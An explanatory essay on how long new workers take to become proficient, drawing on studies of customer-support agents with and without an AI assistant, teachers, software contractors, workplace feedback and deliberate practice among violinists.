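How long a new clerk at a wholesaler takes to learn the job depends on what the employer counts as having learned it. The clerk might send out invoices without anyone checking them after two weeks, earn the business more than their wages after two months, and keep getting better at handling late payers for years. Someone who says the job takes six months to learn could be using any of these standards, so you can learn little from a time to proficiency without knowing which standard it refers to.

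### Four standards for one job

People often confuse four standards of proficiency: working unsupervised, being worth more than one costs, matching the average colleague, and no longer improving. Customer support shows that workers can reach these standards at very different times. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) measured how many customers' problems were resolved per hour by each of 5,172 agents doing technical support for a company that sells business software. New agents started at about 1.8 an hour, and those who worked without AI assistance reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months.

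If proficiency means working unsupervised, these agents reached it in their first month. They were resolving problems on their own, although a manager gave each of them feedback once a week.

Whether the agents were worth more than they cost depends on prices. Suppose each resolved problem is worth $10 to the company, an agent costs $20 an hour, and the number of problems the agent resolves per hour rises steadily from 1.8 to 2.5 over nine months. The agent's work is worth $18 an hour at first and passes $20 after about two and a half months. The company loses money until then and recovers those losses just after the fifth month. If it also spent $5,000 on recruitment and initial training, an agent who works 160 hours a month and stays at 2.5 problems an hour after the ninth month takes a little more than a year to cover all the costs.

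Matching the average colleague takes less time. Agents who later received an AI assistant averaged about 2.0 an hour before they got it, and a newcomer improving at the same steady rate would reach that in the third month. This is a fairly low bar because the average colleague is often quite new too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. In jobs where people stay for decades, catching up with the average colleague would take much longer.

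It is hardest to tell when someone has stopped improving, because a plateau can look like the end of learning. Agents with the AI assistant later resolved more than 3 problems an hour, so the plateau at 2.5 was not the limit for a person with better help.

### Estimates from workers and employers

Few employers count output this carefully, so most figures that cover many occupations come from surveys. *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?*, by Davies, Felstead and colleagues, reports on interviews with 2,824 British workers, most of them conducted in 2024. Interviewers asked workers how long it took them, after they first started "this type of job", to learn to do it well. About half said six months or longer, and that share has barely changed since 1997.

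The question is about a type of job, so a nurse who has worked at four hospitals would presumably answer for nursing, not for the latest hospital. Workers also decide for themselves what "well" means, and some have to remember how well they did the job decades ago.

More education beforehand doesn't seem to have replaced learning on the job. In 2006, 31% of workers said an applicant for their job would need a graduate-level qualification, and by 2024 that had risen to 46%. The share who needed at least six months to do the job well stayed about the same. Jobs may have become harder at the same rate as workers became better prepared, or employers may be asking for degrees that the work doesn't require.

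American employers gave much shorter times. The book *On-the-Job Training* compares surveys from 1982 and 1992 in which employers estimated how many weeks a newcomer with the right schooling but no experience would need to become "fully trained and qualified" in the job they had most recently filled. The median answer was just under seven weeks in 1982 and six weeks in 1992. Three quarters of the answers were 24 weeks or less, but the top tenth were a year or more, which pulled the average up to between 20 and 22 weeks.

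The British and American figures may conflict less than they seem to. An employer may consider a clerk fully trained once the clerk knows every procedure, while the clerk remembers taking much longer to do the work well. Asking about the last person hired also overrepresents jobs with high turnover. A shop owner who replaces the cashier every few months and the accountant every ten years will nearly always answer about a cashier, and cashiers probably learn their job faster. The 1982 survey also oversampled low-income workers, but the 1992 survey did not and found similar results.

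Neither set of results separates occupations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* reports a 2003 study by the bank Mellon that compares three broad groups of jobs. New hires took an average of eight weeks to reach full productivity in clerical jobs, 20 weeks in professional jobs and more than 26 weeks in executive jobs. The order is plausible, but full productivity is much harder to recognise in an executive than in a clerk, so the executive figure deserves the least confidence.

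### Measured progress in support and teaching

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems and also show whether something other than time can speed up learning. The AI assistant in the customer support study suggested replies while agents chatted with customers, and the agents decided whether to use them. Its developer had built it on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and trained it further on the company's past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

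Agents who had the assistant from their first day were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. On several measures, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Another group got the assistant in their fifth month. Until then they had improved at the slower rate of agents without it, and afterwards they improved at the faster rate of agents who had it from the start.

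Managers chose who got the assistant, and the agents they chose were already somewhat more productive, so part of the difference between the curves may come from that choice. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared agents with their own earlier records. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. Agents in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while agents with more than a year's experience showed no gain. This is consistent with the assistant giving newcomers knowledge that experienced agents already had.

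Some of the newcomers' gain seems to have been lasting skill rather than reliance on the assistant. Software failures sometimes left agents without suggestions for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the improvement grew with the months they had used it. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, however, and the estimates are noisy.

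The assistant helped the best agents less, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also suggests that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

Teachers improve over a much longer period. *Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market* (Papay and Kraft, 2014) used nine years of records on more than 3,500 teachers in a large school district in the southern United States to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test scores. Over teachers' first five years, that contribution grew by about 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.05 in reading. The gain in mathematics would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. These five years accounted for about half of a teacher's total improvement.

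Many policymakers had believed that teachers stop improving after three to five years, partly because of a statistical problem. A teacher gains a year of experience every calendar year, so rising scores could come from the teacher improving or from a change across the whole district, such as smaller classes. Researchers often dealt with this by assuming that teachers with more than ten years' experience no longer improve, and treating any rise in their results as the effect of a district-wide change.

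If veterans improve by 2 points a year and novices by 10, the method attributes the veterans' 2 points to a change in the district and subtracts them from everyone's improvement. Novices then appear to improve by only 8 points and veterans not at all. The method therefore can't detect late improvement, and it understates early improvement.

Papay and Kraft compared four models with different assumptions. In the three they considered more reliable, mathematics teachers improved roughly 45% to 60% as much between their fifth and fifteenth years as in their first five. The evidence for reading was less consistent. The estimates come from following the same teachers over time, so they don't simply reflect weaker teachers leaving. But they include the effects of courses and formal training as well as experience, and students' test scores measure only part of what teachers do.

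The table below lists these figures from short to long. Because the standards differ, a longer time doesn't always mean a harder job.

| Job | Time | Standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical recent hire's job, US | 6 to 7 weeks (median) | Fully trained and qualified, by the employer's estimate | *On-the-Job Training* |
| Clerical work | 8 weeks | Full productivity | MIT Sloan Management Review |
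| Customer support with an AI assistant | 2 months | 2.5 problems resolved an hour | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Professional work | 20 weeks | Full productivity | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Executive work | More than 26 weeks | Full productivity | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Customer support without an AI assistant | 8 to 10 months | 2.5 problems resolved an hour | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
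| Slowest tenth of recent hires' jobs, US | A year or more | Fully trained and qualified, by the employer's estimate | *On-the-Job Training* |
| School teaching | 5 years | Half of total improvement | Papay and Kraft |
| Mathematics teaching | More than 10 years | No longer improving | Papay and Kraft |

### Slow skill or missing local knowledge

How long a newcomer takes to become proficient depends partly on whether they lack general skill or knowledge of the particular workplace. They can learn some workplace knowledge in an afternoon from a colleague or good notes, but they can't gain the skill of a teacher with ten years' experience that way.

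The Mellon study's figures are for people hired from outside. Employees who transferred from elsewhere in the company got up to speed about twice as fast. Their knowledge of the company's people, systems and unwritten rules probably explains only some of the difference, because they may also have had more relevant experience, and managers had seen their work before choosing them.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, made a more direct comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It took real issues (requests to fix or improve something) from one of its own code repositories. The people who maintain that code resolved the issues and recorded how long they took. METR then gave issues to outside contractors from a pool of professionals with relevant experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. There are contractor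 times for four of the issues.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min |
| Part of a two-part issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min |

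The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long. Maintainers graded the results and found that the contractor's solution to the statistical task needed minor changes before they could use it. Writing comments is easy for any programmer, so most of the 88 extra minutes on that task were probably spent working out what the files did and what the comments should say.

Some contractors also didn't know tools or techniques that programmers commonly use outside METR. One asked about the meaning of "bootstrapping", a standard statistical method. Someone who had used these tools in another job would have been faster, even without knowing anything about METR's code. In a separate review of recordings from other tasks, METR found that people doing short tasks spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

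The last column of the table shows that contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than maintainers on all four tasks, even though one task took a maintainer four times as long as the others. If contractors were simply slower workers, the extra time should have grown with the task. A roughly fixed delay looks more like the time needed to get oriented, and a contractor who stayed would not have to repeat most of that work on every issue. On a task that takes a maintainer four hours, an 80-minute delay would make the contractor only a third slower. However, four tasks are far too few to establish this, and METR did not follow the contractors to see how quickly they caught up.

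METR also gave the issues to AI models from 2024. These models had knowledge of the tools that had puzzled the contractors but seemed to handle the wider context of the code poorly. None completed the comment-writing task in about 30 attempts. The models are too old to show what current ones can do, but their results suggest that a model can have general knowledge without enough knowledge of a particular codebase.

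### Are new staff unproductive for six months?

Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people often say employees are "not net productive until six months or more on the job", but he gives no source.

The closest published figure comes from Michael Watkins's management book *The First 90 Days*, which puts the average time for a typical mid-level leader who has just been promoted or joined from outside to break even at 6.2 months. Watkins defines the break-even point as when a leader has contributed as much value to the organisation as they have consumed. According to *Is your speed to productivity for new hires where it should* (2017), a post on a training blog, the figure is an average of estimates by 210 chief executives. The claim Patel repeats may have nothing to do with this book, since many managers could arrive at a round number like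 six months by themselves.

In a review of *The First 90 Days*, Jeffrey Marshall called the figure "something of a leap of faith" and said such a thing can't be measured. His criticism seems fair for managers, whose value to a company is hard to measure, but it is too pessimistic for jobs like customer support, where a company can at least compare the number of problems an agent resolves with the agent's cost.

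People also easily extend the figure from managers to all employees. HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication, still applies it only to mid-level managers. The 2017 blog post uses it to calculate that cutting a manager's break-even time to three months would save about $26,500 in salary. It then applies that saving to a company that hires 100 new employees a year, whatever their jobs, and gets $2.6 million.

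"Net productive" can mean that a worker's output this week exceeds this week's cost, or that the worker has repaid everything the employer has spent so far. By the first definition, the six-month claim looks wrong for most jobs. A worker who will eventually be worth employing should become net productive before reaching full productivity, and about three quarters of the American employers put full training at less than six months. The Mellon study did too for clerical and professional work. The American average of about five months is close to the popular claim, but a minority of jobs that take much longer to learn pulls it up.

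New support agents resolved 72% as many problems per hour as agents with eight to ten months' experience. If an experienced agent's work is worth at least 1.4 times what the agent costs, a new agent on the same pay does enough work to cover that cost from the first month.

That calculation leaves out the time other people spend helping the new hire. In the 1992 American survey, managers and supervisors gave a new hire an average of 59 hours of informal training in the first three months, and co-workers gave another 33. The total is a little under a fifth of a full-time newcomer's working hours in that period. This help noticeably raises the cost of a new hire, but for most jobs not by enough to delay weekly break-even to six months.

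If recruitment is expensive, a new worker can easily take more than six months to repay their full cost, even in a simple job. The support agent in the earlier example covered their weekly cost in the third month but took over a year to repay the full cost. The time to full repayment depends as much on what the company spent on hiring as on how fast the agent learned, so it is weak evidence about learning.

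The weekly version is most plausible for executives and some managers, who may need months to understand an organisation before their decisions improve it. It could also hold for programmers who join a large and badly documented system, if they need another hour or two to orient themselves in each new part of the code. It fits teaching poorly, even though teachers keep improving for longer than anyone else in the table, because a first-year teacher takes a full class from the first day of term and the pupils learn a good deal that year.

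## What feedback at work consists of and how well it works

Without feedback, a worker could repeat a task for years and have no reason to do it differently. Feedback improves performance on average, but it made performance worse in a surprisingly large share of experiments.

### A claims handler's first month

Researchers long studied feedback mainly as something a supervisor gives, usually in an annual review. In 1983 Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings pointed out that employees also look for it, either by asking someone directly or by watching how other people behave and react and drawing their own conclusions. Asking may make a person look unsure of the job, so people sometimes don't ask when an answer would help them.

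Suppose an insurer hires Nadia to settle claims for water damage to homes. She decides eight claims a day, or 160 in her first month of 20 working days. The counts in this table are invented to illustrate a plausible month.

| Kind of feedback | Signals in the month (illustrative) | Usual delay | Detail | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results visible in the task (software warnings) | 90 | Seconds | Names the missing or inconsistent entry | High, but only for what the software checks |
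| Answers to her own questions | 40 | Minutes | As much as she asks for | Depends on whom she asks |
| Corrections by a colleague | 25 | A day | Names the error, often with the reason | Fairly high |
| Customers' reactions | 12 | Days or weeks | Mostly about the amount or the wait | Low |
| Comments from her manager | 4 | A week | One or two general points | Moderate, since the manager reads few files |
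| Formal appraisal | 1 | A month | A score from 1 to 5 | Low |

Nadia learns the forms within days from the software's warnings. But no warning appears when she pays for a floor that the policy doesn't cover. An auditor sampling old files may find that mistake a year later, or nobody may ever find it. In some fields, even experienced people learn little from outcomes.

Customers' reactions could mislead Nadia. Suppose she wrongly refuses six claims in the month and wrongly pays six others. Four of the six people she wrongly refused complain, and so do six people she was right to refuse. Two customers thank her, and nobody reports an overpayment. If she went only by these 12 reactions, she would start paying more claims, which would bring fewer complaints and more overpayments.

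Questions are the only kind of feedback she can direct at a particular gap in her knowledge, such as how to value a ceiling. She depends on corrections to learn about rules she has never heard of, because she can't know to ask about them. A senior handler checks all 40 of her decisions in the first week and one in five after that, and corrects 25 of the 64 decisions checked. Her manager, who sees her once a week, may notice a problem that no single correction would reveal, such as spending too long on small claims.

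One of the corrections reads, "We cover a pipe that bursts but not one that has leaked for months, so look for rot or staining before you pay for a floor." If about 12 of her claims each month depend on that distinction, the correction applies to more than 140 decisions over the next year, including those nobody will check. If the senior handler had misremembered the policy, the correction would do harm on the same scale.

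At the end of the month, her manager gives her a 3 out of 5. From this she learns that she is doing better than someone with a 2 and worse than someone with a 4, but not which of her 160 decisions were wrong, or why. Suppose there are ten rules like the one about leaks, and she may have each one right or wrong. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Four monthly scores on a five-point scale can distinguish at most 5⁴, or 625. So even if the manager scored perfectly and nothing else affected the score, she would need at least five months of ratings to find out which rules she had wrong. In practice it would take far longer, because she would have to change her decisions on purpose to see how the score changed.

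Scores in reinforcement learning often have the same limitation, although a model in training can attempt a task many more times than a claims handler can.

### How much of a rating reflects the rater

Managers don't rate performance with perfect accuracy. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed two sets of ratings, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. The researchers then estimated how much of the variance in the ratings (how widely they differ) came from each of several causes.

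The raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in one set and 53% in the other, while the performance of the person being rated accounted for only 21% and 25%. Random error made up 11% and 18%, and the rater's position in the organisation had only a small effect. If Nadia gets a 3 and a new colleague under a different manager gets a 4, the gap probably reflects the managers more than the work. If one manager rated them both, that manager's general strictness would affect both ratings equally, but a preference for one of them would still distort the comparison.

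These ratings were meant to help managers develop. The percentages might be different when pay depends on the ratings, because raters may then have other reasons to skew their scores.

More recent work on supervisors has found similar results. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found that differences related to the rater explained more than 49% of the variance in two samples, while a general effect for the employee explained more than 27%. Separate aspects of performance, such as teamwork or communication, explained between 1% and 11%. An appraisal form that rates each competency separately may therefore record little more than the same overall impression several times.

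Two supervisors can rate the same employee differently without either being wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that one may mostly see the employee dealing with clients while the other sees them organising deliveries, and the employee may really be better at one than the other. Two supervisors' ratings of the same person are usually estimated to correlate at about 0.52. In studies where two raters watched the same person at the same time in the same setting, provisional estimates are around 0.8. Those studies come from a few occupations, such as healthcare and occupational safety, where good work may be easier to recognise, but they suggest that a fair part of the disagreement comes from seeing different work.

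Researchers also disagree about whether a rater's position affects their ratings. Scullen and colleagues built on an earlier argument that two peers' ratings are no more alike than a peer's and a boss's. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* takes the opposite view. If position does matter, a boss and a peer would each have something to add.

Averaging several ratings helps. If single ratings correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent ratings:

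reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

When one supervisor's rating has a reliability of 0.52, averaging the ratings of two supervisors raises it to 0.68, and averaging four raises it to 0.81. Few employees have four supervisors who know their work, and even with a highly reliable average, Nadia still wouldn't know which rule she had got wrong.

### How often feedback helps

Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the most influential review of feedback's effects, pools 607 effects from 23,663 observations and finds that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of the people who didn't. But more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that performance was worse with feedback than without it.

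Chance alone can't explain why more than a third of the effects were negative. There were only about 39 observations per effect, but on a rough calculation, if feedback had the same true effect of 0.41 everywhere, experiments of that size would produce a negative result about a tenth of the time. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error was not the reason, and they couldn't explain the negative effects by whether the feedback itself was positive or negative.

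They proposed instead that the effect depends on whether feedback directs a person's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying to reach a goal, or to their view of themselves. They expected feedback to become less effective as attention moved from the task to the self. Telling Nadia "Look for staining before you pay for a floor" keeps her thinking about floors, while telling her "You're one of our weakest new starters" will probably make her wonder whether she will keep her job. Praise could backfire for the same reason, if it makes her care more about looking clever than about the next claim.

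Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary. They tested it by comparing kinds of feedback across studies. Such comparisons can show that one kind tends to go with weaker results, but they can't show very well that attention is the cause. Their average also leaves out much of what happens at work. *Feedback Interventions* defines an intervention as providing people with information about their performance, so Nadia's discovery that a form won't submit would not count.

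Medicine has much more evidence from actual workplaces. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often a health professional follows a standard, such as ordering a recommended test, then shows them the result. *Audit and feedback*, a review updated in March 2025 by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials up to June 2020. Most participants were doctors, and the trials most often concerned ordering tests or prescribing.

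In the 177 trials that compared feedback with a control group and reported suitable outcomes, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average was 6.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. If doctors prescribed correctly for 60 of every 100 patients, feedback would raise that to about 63 based on the median or 66 based on the weighted average. A quarter of the outcomes improved by 8.6 points or more, and at least a quarter didn't improve.

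Feedback may not account for all of these modest gains, because more than half of the groups in the trials also received education for clinicians, and some received reminders. Improvements were larger where feedback came with more of these extras and where performance had started lower. The reviewers rated the evidence on the average effect as moderately certain and judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

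The reviewers also found larger gains when feedback concerned the individual rather than the whole team, came through a respected colleague the recipient already knew, involved some discussion, and included a specific plan for improving. Most of this fits the idea that feedback should keep attention on the task. But comparing doctors with top performers also went with larger gains, although this might be expected to turn their attention to themselves, possibly because a top performer's figures show what is achievable and the plan gives the doctor a way to act on them. Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers made no significant difference.

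These patterns mostly come from comparing one trial with another, so they could reflect other differences between the trials. For example, trials that gave feedback repeatedly found smaller effects, which the reviewers did not expect. Repetition may annoy people or lead them to stop reading the reports, but hospitals may also be more likely to repeat feedback on habits that are hard to change. The evidence for including a comparison with peers is better, because some trials directly tested feedback with the comparison against feedback without it, and their results favoured including it.

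### Whether the gains last

A doctor who already knows the guideline can improve an audit score just by being more careful during the audit. That would help patients, but it would not be learning on the job unless the extra care lasted. Taylor and Tyler (2012), in *The effect of evaluation on teacher performance*, followed teachers after their evaluation had ended.

The researchers studied 105 experienced teachers in Cincinnati, Ohio, whose district evaluated them for a full year. A high-performing teacher from another school observed each teacher in class three times, and a school administrator observed them once. The observers scored dozens of specific skills, gave written comments after every visit, and met with the teacher at least once to discuss the feedback. *Can Teacher Evaluation Improve Teaching?*, an Education Next article by the same researchers, reports that these teachers had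 been in the job for 8 to 17 years before their first rigorous evaluation.

The district had set the year of that evaluation long in advance, mainly based on when it hired the teacher, so teachers couldn't wait for a year with a good class. Taylor and Tyler compared pupils' test scores before, during and after each teacher's evaluation. Math scores were 0.05 standard deviations higher during the evaluation year than before it, although this estimate was not consistently significant. In later years, they were 0.11 standard deviations higher than before the evaluation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 55th.

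The gain grew after the observers left. This is good evidence that the teachers had learned something or changed their habits, because the gain should have shrunk if they had only been making an effort for the observers. In Education Next, Taylor and Tyler compare the gain with Jonah Rockoff's estimate of how much teachers improve over their first two years in the job. His estimate was about 0.10 standard deviations on a test of mathematical calculation and about half that on a test of mathematical concepts.

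Taylor and Tyler couldn't identify what produced the improvement. The final scores are an unlikely cause, since more than 90% of teachers scored in the top two of four categories. Observers scored individual skills and lessons much less leniently, and Taylor and Tyler suspect that this detailed feedback mattered more. But a year of evaluation also gives teachers reasons to reflect on their work and discuss it with colleagues.

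The teachers who had been least effective improved most. This could be partly luck, because a teacher who looks weak after a run of difficult classes will tend to look better later anyway. Luck is less likely to explain why teachers with low observation scores also improved more. There was no detectable effect on reading, possibly because children learn much of it outside reading lessons.

The programme cost about $7,500 for each teacher it evaluated, almost all of it for the evaluators' salaries. It also took good teachers out of their own classrooms, and less experienced teachers probably took over many of those classes.

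Large-scale attempts at something similar have gone badly. Many American states reformed how they evaluated teachers, with encouragement from the Obama administration. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) found that on average the reforms had no effect on pupils' achievement, and could rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations, about a seventh of the later gain in Cincinnati. More rigorous systems did not clearly do better.

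Bleiberg and colleagues suggest that political opposition and a lack of capacity may have undermined the reforms, and that states did not raise pay to offset lower job satisfaction and security. They also suggest that results like Cincinnati's may not generalise. With only 105 teachers, the Cincinnati study could easily have overestimated the gain. It still makes it plausible that detailed feedback from skilled colleagues can produce lasting improvement in people with a decade of experience, but a state can't expect the same result just by requiring evaluations.

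### What feedback costs the people who give it

Cincinnati paid its evaluators to evaluate full time. In most workplaces, colleagues have to fit feedback around their own work, and how much they give may depend on where they sit. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied this among software engineers at a large American online retailer in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023).

Before an engineer's changes could go live, other engineers had to review the code and comment on it in writing. The data covers 174,014 of these comments on the work of 1,055 engineers between August 2019 and December 2020. While the offices were open, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments per program than those on split teams, or about two more.

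Most of this gap disappeared when the offices closed in the pandemic and everyone worked apart. Emanuel and colleagues compared each engineer's feedback before and after the closures, and estimate that losing proximity cut the number of comments by 18.3%. Engineers who had sat with their teammates saw a larger drop in comments from teammates, but not from other teams, so it is unlikely that their teams simply had projects that needed more discussion.

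The number of useful comments fell slightly more than the number of comments overall. The researchers hired outside engineers to judge a sample of 5,377 comments, and used those judgements to train a program that predicted the quality of the rest. Comments predicted to be helpful, well reasoned, actionable or likely to change the code fell by 21% to 23%.

All of this feedback was given online, so there was no technical reason for distance to matter. Sitting together seems to have made it easier to ask questions. While the offices were open, engineers near their teammates asked 48.4% more follow-up questions about their reviews. Being a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced comments as much as being in another state, probably because teams with even one distant member held their daily meetings by video.

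After losing proximity, women received 3.7 fewer comments per program and men about 1.0 fewer. Women also got feedback from fewer people, while the number for men changed little. We would expect this if asking at a distance is socially harder for women, although the data doesn't show what the engineers were thinking.

The extra comments appear to have had a lasting effect. During the closures, when everyone worked remotely and got similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their teams were 2.4 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months and 3.1 points less likely to introduce a serious bug. Comments on earlier programs couldn't have directly fixed this later code, so the engineers had probably learned from them. Engineers who had sat with their teams for more months also tended to write better code.

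The size of the bug result is hard to believe. Only 3.5% of all programs in the data had such a bug, so a fall of 3.1 points from anywhere near that level would nearly eliminate them. Engineers were also not assigned to teams at random, although whether a team sat together often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby. The direction of the result is more convincing, especially since a similar pattern appeared after the company called people back to the office for three days a week. Engineers on teams based in the same place then introduced fewer bugs, and the improvement was nearly twice as large among those new to the company.

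Giving this feedback reduced output, mostly among senior engineers. Before the offices closed, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main body of code than those on split teams. Engineers there typically wrote about two a month. The difference disappeared when the offices closed and returned with the three-day rule. When the researchers presented the results at the company, a senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

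Senior engineers might write more programs this month if they stayed at home, but newer engineers would get less help and probably write worse code for years. Some of the benefit of that help went to other employers, which weakened the company's incentive to pay for it. The company paid engineers who had sat with their teams about the same as those who hadn't, and during the closures 1.2% of the first group left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of the second.

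## Deliberate practice, and when experience fails to teach

A reviewer's comment can show an engineer how to fix a fault, but the same kind of fault may not come up again for months. Deliberate practice gives a person many attempts at one difficulty in a short time. Psychologists agree that it helps people improve, but they disagree about what counts as deliberate practice and how much of the difference in skill between people it explains.

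### Practice, work and play

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) defines deliberate practice as activities specially designed to improve a person's performance. The learner has to make an effort to improve, understand the task after brief instruction, get immediate and informative feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses the learner's errors, chooses exercises to fix them and decides when to move on to something harder. The learner can do the exercises alone between lessons.

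Work offers less opportunity for deliberate practice because people have to perform well at a particular time. Mistakes have consequences, so workers rely on methods they know instead of trying ones that might be better. For example, experienced users of a computer program often stick to a few commands and never learn the more efficient ones. Play carries less risk, but people do it for enjoyment and without an explicit goal. Repetition alone doesn't focus attention on a weakness, so someone who plays a piece of music from start to finish every evening can repeat the same wrong fingering for years.

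Ericsson and colleagues illustrate the difference with baseball. In a three-hour game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, one or two of which test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter could get several hundred, with as many as necessary aimed at that weakness.

Nadia, the claims handler, could practise in a similar way. About 12 of her claims each month depend on whether a pipe burst or had leaked for months. A senior handler could pick out 40 old files that depend on this distinction, and Nadia could decide each one and immediately see the correct answer. In an afternoon, she would get more than three months' worth of experience with the rule, and none of her mistakes would cost a customer anything.

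She would get tired if she spent every afternoon like this. Ericsson and colleagues cite training studies in which the benefits shrank after two hours of practice a day and almost disappeared after four. They also argue that deliberate practice isn't enjoyable in itself, so people need another reason to do it.

Without such a reason, experienced workers may settle well below what they could achieve. In one early study that Ericsson and colleagues describe, typesetters with about ten years' experience improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus. Some of this gain may have come from extra effort rather than new skill, but the typesetters had been working below their limit.

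### The violinists in Berlin and Cleveland

To test whether practice could explain differences among experts, Ericsson and colleagues studied violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part. The researchers compared them with ten good violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. The three groups had the same mix of men and women and were similar in age.

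Twenty-seven of the 30 students gave practising alone the highest rating for relevance to improving their playing. The researchers asked how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin, and added up the hours to age 18. The best group averaged 7,410 hours, the good group 5,301 and the music education students 3,420. Ten middle-aged violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras reported an average of 7,336 hours by that age, close to the best students' average.

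Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice could largely explain differences in how well people eventually perform. They rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports. The writer Malcolm Gladwell later popularised the idea that 10,000 hours of practice makes a person an expert. The best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours by age 20, but that figure was an average, not the amount needed to become an expert. In another study, chess masters had practised for anywhere from about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours.

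The students also had to remember how much they had practised as children. Their estimates of their current practice were about five hours a week higher than their diaries showed. The overstatement was similar in all three groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gaps between them. A more serious problem is that the interviewers may have known which group each student belonged to and unintentionally influenced the answers.

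*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, Ohio. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study or that there were groups.

| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
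| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The less accomplished students had again practised least. The best group had practised less on average than the good group, but with 13 people in each group this difference could easily be due to chance. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, compared with 48% in Berlin. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Berlin figure combines the top two groups and compares them with the third.

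The Cleveland students had entered many more competitions than the Berlin students. If they were also better players, practice may do less to distinguish players at the very top. The difference between the two studies' results could also come from the stricter interviews or from luck in two small samples. Whatever the explanation, practice clearly separated the top two groups from the third, but it now looks doubtful that it separates the best violinists from the good ones.

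### What "variance explained" means

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies covering 11,135 people. On average, the amount of deliberate practice explained 12% of the variance in performance. It explained 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

These percentages are squared correlations, which makes them look smaller than the differences they describe. The correlation in music was 0.46. If practice and performance both follow a bell curve, a musician who has practised one standard deviation more than average would be expected to play better than about 68% of musicians.

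The share of variance that practice explains also depends on how much people differ in the time they spend practising. Suppose every 100 hours of practice adds one point to a person's test score, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of 10 points and is unrelated to practice. In a group where practice time has a standard deviation of 500 hours, practice explains 20% of the variance in scores (25 out of 125). In a group where the standard deviation is only 100 hours, it explains about 1% (1 out of 101), even though an hour of practice helps both groups equally. If everyone had practised for the same time, practice would explain none of the variance, even if they had all learned everything they knew through practice.

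The percentages can also exaggerate the benefit of practice. A child who finds the violin easy may practise more because it is going well, and ability would then explain part of what looks like the effect of practice. To measure that effect, researchers would ideally assign some people to practise and others not to. Macnamara and colleagues excluded such experiments because they wanted to know how far differences in practice account for differences between people.

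Macnamara and colleagues estimate that if practice and performance were each measured with a reliability of 0.8, correcting for measurement error would raise the average share of variance in performance that practice explains from 12% to 19%, and the share for games to 41%. But practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past practice, and only 5% in studies that recorded practice as it happened. People who perform well may remember practising more than they did, though the two kinds of study could also differ in other ways.

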